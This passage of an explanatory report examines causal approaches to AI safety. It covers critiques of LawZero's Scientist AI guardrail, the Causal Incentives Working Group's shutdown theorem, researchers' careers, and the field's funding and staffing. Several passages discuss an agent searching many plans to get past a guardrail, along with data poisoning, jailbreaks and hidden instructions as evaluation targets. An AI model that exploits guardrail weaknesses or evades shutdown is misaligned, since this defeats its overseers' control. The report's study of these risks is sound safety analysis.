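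Cost is a more practical worry. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said the approach requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data. But the formal design does not start from an existing language model, so someone would have to rewrite a vast dataset and train a new network from scratch. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, which is little compared with what leading developers spend.

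Fine-tuning an existing model would be much cheaper, and Bengio and colleagues say such experiments could provide evidence for the approach. But the safety bound would not easily apply to a fine-tuned model. $R_{\text{shell}}$ measures the share of dangerous Predictors at the start of training, and a model that has already learned to imitate people might start with the habits the design is meant to avoid.

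Critics also point out that an honest Predictor could help people with bad intentions and would not stop anyone else from building a dangerous agent. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, accepts that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the Predictor. The paper also excludes hostile queries, interactions between several Predictors, and a prior or dataset designed to cause harm. It claims partial protection against data poisoning, since a planted falsehood enters the data only as something a source said. An attack on the software that labels the data could still succeed.

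Agents are probably the most important exclusion, because LawZero promotes the Predictor as a guardrail for other AI systems and says that agentic extensions are a focus of its current research. The rarity argument is much weaker here. It assumes that serious harm requires the Predictor's own mistakes to be coordinated, but an agent that searches for a way past the guardrail can do the coordinating itself. If the guardrail wrongly approved one harmful plan in a million, and an agent generated ten million such plans, about ten would pass. When asked about this, Bengio said that developers would have to design the agents not to exploit weaknesses in the guardrail, and that he had plans for doing so.

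LawZero also says that the design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Better estimates of harm should improve both. But when the Predictor is justifiably uncertain about harm, a cautious guardrail will block many harmless answers, so developers would still have to choose between safety and usefulness.

### How to test the argument

Bengio and colleagues propose a test that could refute their claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. Researchers would train many Predictors from different random starting points, group them by loss, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many in a narrow loss band would show that the assumed value of $R_{\text{shell}}$ was too small. A related test would check whether gradients or other information available to the optimizer can identify stand-ins for dangerous Predictors among those with similar losses. If so, training might favour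 the dangerous ones by accident.

Showing that dangerous Predictors are rare enough would be much harder. If researchers tested 3,000 independent Predictors from a band and found no dangerous ones, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the dangerous share was below about one in 1,000. Showing that it was below one in a billion by the same method would take about three billion Predictors. The paper acknowledges that such tests cannot certify safety on their own, and suggests borrowing methods for estimating rare states from statistical physics, or finding structural arguments for why the share should be small. Nobody seems to have published results from any of these tests. A first attempt could use small Predictors, and could show whether harmful errors tend to occur independently or have a common cause.

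## Where researchers from this tradition work in AI safety

Running such tests takes people who understand both causal inference and large neural networks, and those people need employers. The causal tradition has a lasting place in AI safety if its researchers hold posts that would outlast any one grant, if they keep publishing on safety, if outsiders use their ideas, and if newcomers can enter the field. Some of these conditions can hold without the others. For example, a professor with a permanent post may publish for decades without anyone using the work, and an institute may hire 200 people and close when its main grant ends.

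### The Causal Incentives Working Group

Ryan Carey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Tom Everitt of DeepMind founded the Causal Incentives Working Group, whose theorems on world models and honesty appear in earlier sections, in late 2020. According to FHI, they wanted to use causal models to study incentives and apply the results to AI safety. The other early members came from Oxford and the University of Toronto.

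The Causal Incentives Working Group lists 17 papers dated from 2021 to 2024. The earliest are mostly about which variables an agent has reason to observe or influence. The group's research also covered fairness, manipulation, shutdown, games between several agents, and generalization by July 2023, when Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) presented it in a conference tutorial, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*.

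A result on shutdown by Carey and Everitt gives an idea of the style. Let $H = 0$ mean that a person orders the system to stop, and $S = 0$ that it does stop. Let $U$ be the utility of what follows. They state three conditions:

1. **Obedience.** The system stops whenever the person orders it to.
2. **Vigilance.** The person gives the order whenever, given what they can observe, stopping has a higher expected utility than the current course.
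3. **Caution.** Stopping has an expected utility of at least zero.

Together, obedience, vigilance and caution imply $\mathbb{E}[U] \ge 0$. If the person gives the order to stop, obedience means that the system stops. If the person doesn't, vigilance means that continuing is expected to be at least as good as stopping. Expected utility is therefore at least that of always stopping, which caution guarantees is zero or above. With a delivery drone, the developer is responsible for obedience and the operator for vigilance, while caution fails if "stop" means dropping onto a motorway. Most of the difficulty is in vigilance, because the operator has to notice that something is wrong.

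In the tutorial, Carey and colleagues also applied the world-model theorem, then unpublished, to CoinRun. The coin never moves in training, so the data show no statistical dependence from which an agent could learn the causal graph. By the theorem, the agent therefore cannot be robust to moving the coin. On a slide about whether generalization needs causal models, they acknowledged that such models are hard to learn and that the best systems did not seem to need them.

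The tutorial named 13 members. Two worked at Google DeepMind and eleven at universities, five of them at Oxford. Six of the 13 have a clear record of later safety work:

| Member | Post in July 2023 | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Everitt | Google DeepMind | World-model theorems (2024), impossibility theorem on honest reporting (2026) |
| Jon Richens | Google DeepMind | The same two papers, and the 2025 theorem on agents with many goals |
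| Francis Rhys Ward | Imperial College London | Impossibility theorem (2026), LawZero's formal safety paper (2026) |
| Matt MacDermott | Imperial College London | Bengio's first Scientist AI proposal (2025) |
| Damiano Fornasiere | University of Barcelona | Non-technical overview of the Scientist AI, as first author |
| Lewis Hammond | University of Oxford | Safety of systems with several AI agents |

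Three of the six lead to Bengio's papers. Carey and colleagues had already cited Bengio's idea of "AI scientists", tools that would be useful without being agents, in the 2023 tutorial, almost two years before LawZero opened.

The other seven were Carey, James Fox, Shreshth Malik, Sebastian Benthall, David Hyland, Milad Kazemi and Reuben Adams. The share of members who stayed in the field is between 46%, if all seven left, and 100%, if none did. The six known cases cannot narrow this range, because people who publish on safety are much easier to find than people who have stopped. Some of the seven may do safety work that does not lead to papers.

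The group has continued to publish. Its own publication list stops in 2024, but members published related theorems in 2025 and June 2026. The work also continued after FHI, Carey's institute, closed in April 2024.

It is harder to judge this group by whether its members hold lasting posts, because it is a network of people employed elsewhere. In 2023, Everitt and Richens had company posts, which depend on the company's continued interest rather than on a research grant. Several of the Oxford and Imperial members were doctoral students, whose posts are temporary, so they would need another job in the field to stay in it.

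Ceriscioli and Mohan, Nayebi, and Yamin and colleagues have all built on the world-model theorems, though none of them was on the 2023 list of members. Their work is theoretical, however, and an AI developer that drew an influence diagram before choosing a training objective would be better evidence that the ideas have practical use.

### LawZero as an employer

Unlike the working group, LawZero pays salaries. It opened in June 2025 with US$30 million from donors, according to Hemmadi's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (2026). Be Giant reports $40 million for the launch, which is probably the same sum in Canadian dollars. The Gates Foundation later added a grant of undisclosed size for new benchmarks and algorithms. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* reported that this brought the total to more than US$35 million.

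Governments followed in February 2026, when Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI the same month. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) describes LawZero's work as a potential area of cooperation under the declaration. On 16 September the two governments announced joint funding.

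Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, wrote that LawZero had secured C$300 million, but LawZero (2026) itself announced "a commitment of up to" that amount, so it may receive less. The full amount would be about six times everything LawZero had raised by the time of the Gates grant. LawZero plans to open an office in Berlin and build computing infrastructure in Canada with two data-centre companies, Hypertec and 5C.

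It is hard to say how long C$300 million would last LawZero. If it employed 200 people at a hypothetical average cost of C$250,000 a year, staff would cost C$50 million a year. The money would then last six years if LawZero spent nothing on computing, or three if half went on computing.

Solomon said that LawZero wanted to raise money to grow to more than 200 staff. It had more than 15 researchers in June 2025, according to *Ex-BrainBox AI boss to lead Bengio's non-profit lab* (Hemmadi, 2025). Wikipedia's *LawZero* lists about 30 employees for 2026. That figure is weakly supported, but it fits the title of a July 2026 profile, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). Reaching 200 from about 30 would mean growing roughly sevenfold.

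LawZero's jobs no longer depend on a single grant, since several private donors have given money and two governments have now promised more. But the governments' share would be so much larger that losing it would end the expansion. The governments also have reasons beyond safety for funding LawZero. The Canadian–German alliance aims to strengthen "sovereign" AI capacity and reduce dependence on foreign technology, and Solomon praised the Scientist AI in similar terms. A later government could decide that another project serves those aims better. Relying on government money is also in some tension with LawZero's stated reason for being a non-profit, which is to protect itself from market and government pressure.

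### Dependence on the founder

Bengio is co-president and scientific director of LawZero, which states in its job notices that its scientific direction is based on research and methods he proposed. LawZero grew out of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, which he also founded, and Riehl reports that many LawZero researchers have ties to Mila.

Bengio's reputation probably explains much of LawZero's early success with donors, ministers and journalists. It also makes the first test harder to pass. If he retired or changed his mind about the Scientist AI, LawZero would have to show that its programme could attract money and staff without him.

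The institute has begun to build a structure that could survive such a change. Sam Ramadori, who previously ran BrainBox AI, became the other co-president in June 2025. LawZero hired Philippe Beaudoin, who co-founded Element AI in 2016, to lead research. Its *Team* page also lists a board of directors, a global advisory council, and outside figures such as the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. It matters more whether anyone besides Bengio sets the scientific direction. The formal safety paper of July 2026 has many authors, which is a good sign, but its main ideas develop proposals Bengio had been making since 2023.

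LawZero's ideas have been used less outside the institute than its funding might suggest. Donors and governments have funded the Scientist AI, but nobody outside LawZero can use it yet. In a job notice, *Technical Product Manager (Applied Research)*, LawZero says it is in the early stages of building the technology. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' models. If those companies adopt the guardrail, the third test will be much easier to judge.

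### Individual careers

Other researchers reached AI safety through universities and AI companies, and some kept their causal methods. One is Victor Veitch, the Chicago statistician behind the theory of counterfactual invariance, who has studied several kinds of system by asking what would happen if one attribute of a text were different. He first applied the theory to text classifiers that rely on irrelevant features. His group then used counterfactuals to define what it means for a language model to represent a concept as a direction, and in 2024 it rewrote texts twice to measure what reward models respond to.

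Francesco Locatello followed a similar path. He co-wrote the 2021 review that set out the agenda of causal representation learning, and in 2026 he co-wrote the analysis of when two sparse autoencoders learn the same features. The later paper applies the question of identifiability from causal representation learning to a tool that safety researchers routinely use. Interpretability seems to be the easiest place for these researchers to continue their work, because they can make any number of exact interventions on a trained network, whereas a biologist has to pay for each one.

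David Krueger stayed in AI safety but changed methods. In 2020 he led the work on risk extrapolation, a method for learning predictors that hold across environments. The same year he published on systems that do better by changing the distribution of their own future inputs, such as a recommender that makes its users more predictable. Carey and colleagues cited this problem in their tutorial. Krueger was later the senior author of the CoinRun paper on goal misgeneralization. His work moved from predictors that fail after a distribution shift, to systems that cause shifts, to agents that pursue the wrong goal after one.

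Krueger's later subjects are further from causal modelling. In 2025 he co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that people could lose control of their institutions step by step without any AI seizing power. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, lists him under assistants that learn what people want and under steering models through their activations. His career is evidence that research on distribution shift can lead to a long career in safety, but it isn't evidence that the field still needs invariance penalties.

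Pavel Izmailov moved in a similar direction. In 2022 he co-wrote a paper showing that retraining only the last layer of a network could match leading methods for removing spurious correlations, including on the Waterbirds photographs. In 2023 he co-wrote OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which tested whether a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels could outperform the weaker model. Both papers study what a network learns from imperfect training data when it already represents something better, and neither requires a causal graph.

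Zhijing Jin's earlier work was closer to causality. With Schölkopf and others, she built a 2023 benchmark that tests whether language models can answer formal causal questions. The following year she was a lead author of a study in which groups of language-model agents shared a limited resource, such as fish in a lake, and often exhausted it. She thus moved from studying causal reasoning in one model to studying cooperation among several, a topic that Lewis Hammond of the working group has also moved to.

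Elizabeth Barnes moved further from this tradition. In 2019, she co-wrote one of the first papers on agents' incentives in causal influence diagrams. She later founded METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and that work draws little on causal diagrams.

PabloAMC is the clearest case of someone leaving. He proposed learning human preferences as causal variables, then turned to quantum algorithms. Nobody had tested the idea, so nothing suggests that he left because it had failed. His case shows how easily a small research direction can stop when it depends on one person, even one with an accepted grant proposal and a planned collaborator.

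### What a handful of careers can establish

These cases show that it is possible for someone trained in causal inference to work on reward models or interpretability while still using causal methods, and for someone who studied spurious correlations to move into alignment at a leading company.

The cases are weak evidence of how often this happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 causality researchers tried safety work in 2020 and 90 gave up within two years. The other ten would have written nearly all of the group's later safety papers. Anyone who traced careers through safety papers would find those ten, all still active, and might conclude that people who enter the field usually stay.

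Estimating the rate requires choosing a group of researchers before knowing what happened to them. The 2023 list of working-group members comes close, but it contains only people who had already joined. A better group would be everyone who published a paper on invariant prediction between 2015 and 2020, followed to the present whether or not they ever mentioned safety. Most of them probably never did, since the original motivation was prediction in medicine, biology and vision.

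These careers also cannot show that a background in causality was what mattered. Izmailov and Krueger were already strong deep learning researchers when language models became central to safety work, and many people with no interest in causal inference moved into that work too. Testing whether the background mattered would require comparing them with similar researchers from other parts of machine learning.

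### How many people do this work

The best available staffing figures come from the same 2025 survey. It estimates full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on a topic count as one. These are the Shallow Review entries closest to the subjects of earlier sections:

| Research agenda | Estimated FTEs | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | 1–10 | 2 |
| Causal abstractions | 10–30 | 3 |
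| Extracting latent knowledge | 20–40 | 9 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning, including goal misgeneralization | 20–70 | 11 |
| AI with quantitative safety guarantees | 10–100 | 5 |
| Sparse coding, including sparse autoencoders | 50–100 | 44 |
| Reverse engineering of networks | 100–200 | 33 |

The two agendas that are causal by definition, the Scientist AI and causal abstractions, together have between 11 and 40 FTEs, compared with at least 100 for reverse engineering alone. The survey has no separate heading for causal incentives or causal representation learning, which suggests that its compilers saw them as contributions to other agendas. This fits the careers of individual researchers, who mostly brought causal ideas to problems that others had already defined.

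Even these wide ranges may be wrong. The compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and describe themselves as non-specialists in almost all the topics. After publication, a commenter from AE Studio, one of the companies covered, pointed out that the titles given for its three listed outputs did not belong to any real work, although the links were correct. The estimate of 1 to 10 FTEs for the Scientist AI is lower than the more than 15 researchers Hemmadi reported at LawZero in June 2025. The compilers may have counted some of those researchers under AI with quantitative safety guarantees, where they also name LawZero. The survey is also not fully independent of LawZero, because Tomáš Gavenčiak is associated with both the survey and LawZero's 2026 paper.

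Adding up the whole column would count some people more than once, because they appear in several rows. For example, Atticus Geiger, who developed causal abstraction for neural networks, is listed under causal abstractions, reverse engineering and a third topic not shown here.

The opposite error is also likely. The *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counted organizations that focus on AI safety or contribute significantly to it, and a commenter thought it had missed dozens of others. A count of organizations is especially likely to miss people like Veitch, who work in ordinary university departments and publish on safety alongside other subjects. Their permanent posts may be the most secure in the tradition because no safety funder can end them, but tenure also lets them turn to another subject at any time.

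The survey covers the year to November 2025, so it predates the government money. If LawZero reaches 200 staff, it could employ more people than the combined upper estimates for the Scientist AI and causal abstractions. Whether those people would count as researchers from the causal tradition depends on whom it hires.

### What employers ask for

LawZero's notice for a *Senior ML Research Scientist* requires three to five years of deep learning research, particularly with frontier models, and experience training or adapting such models. Transfer learning and domain adaptation count as relevant settings, so someone from out-of-distribution generalization would have part of the required background. The notice lists experience with probabilistic graphical models or natural language processing as optional and does not mention causal inference.

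For its *AI Safety Research Scientist (ML focus)* post, LawZero requires research experience in technical AI safety and a record of designing and running machine learning experiments. It prefers people who have worked on topics such as eliciting latent knowledge, agent foundations (the theory of what agents are and how they reason) or AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. LawZero again does not mention causality. For both posts, it prefers a PhD but will take exceptional candidates without one.

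The closest match for a theorist is LawZero's *Mathematical Scientist for AI* role, which involves working closely with Bengio on the formal requirements of the Scientist AI and proving probabilistic safety guarantees "under finite data and compute constraints". Someone who has proved identifiability theorems would know the style of argument, but most of those theorems assume unlimited data, an assumption this work cannot make. The open questions in the safety argument, such as how many dangerous Predictors share a given training loss, also belong more to the theory of neural networks than to causal inference.

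LawZero is also looking for someone to lead evaluations. The duties listed in its *Director Evaluations* include testing the guardrail against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), hidden instructions and poisoned data. These attacks are distribution shifts chosen by an adversary. Causality researchers are used to asking which mechanisms a shift changes, but they have less experience with an adversary who studies the defence and picks the worst shift available.

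These notices describe the needs of one employer. LawZero does not ask for causal expertise by name, though an institute built around a causal framework might be expected to want it more than most. This suggests that such knowledge is an advantage within a broader set of skills, probably because LawZero already has people who can write down the framework but lacks a working system.

Researchers can also move into AI safety without changing jobs. The Causal Incentives Working Group has invited people who work on related topics to contact Everitt and join its meetings. The Government of Canada (2025) announced a partnership with the United Kingdom that offers alignment researchers grants of up to $1.8 million and access to more computing power than universities usually have. The grants are open to several disciplines, including computer science and cognitive science, so a causality researcher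 could apply while keeping a university post. Bengio sits on this partnership's advisory board too. A grant of this kind can start a research group but cannot sustain it in the long term.

A researcher who comes from causal inference would need to learn three things for most of these posts. The first is how to train and fine-tune large language models, including the engineering needed to run experiments on many processors at once. The second is how to design experiments on language models, where the true variables are unknown, unlike in the synthetic data used in causal representation learning. The third is the safety literature, particularly on how a capable system could pass a test and still fail later.

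A newcomer could learn all three from a small project. The experiment with the characters "Alice" and "Bob" used a model with a billion parameters, which fits on a single graphics card. A newcomer could repeat it with several kinds of label, work out which label determines the model's behavior, and check the answer by intervening on the model's activations. This would apply familiar causal reasoning to a problem that safety researchers already care about, and give the newcomer results to show an employer.
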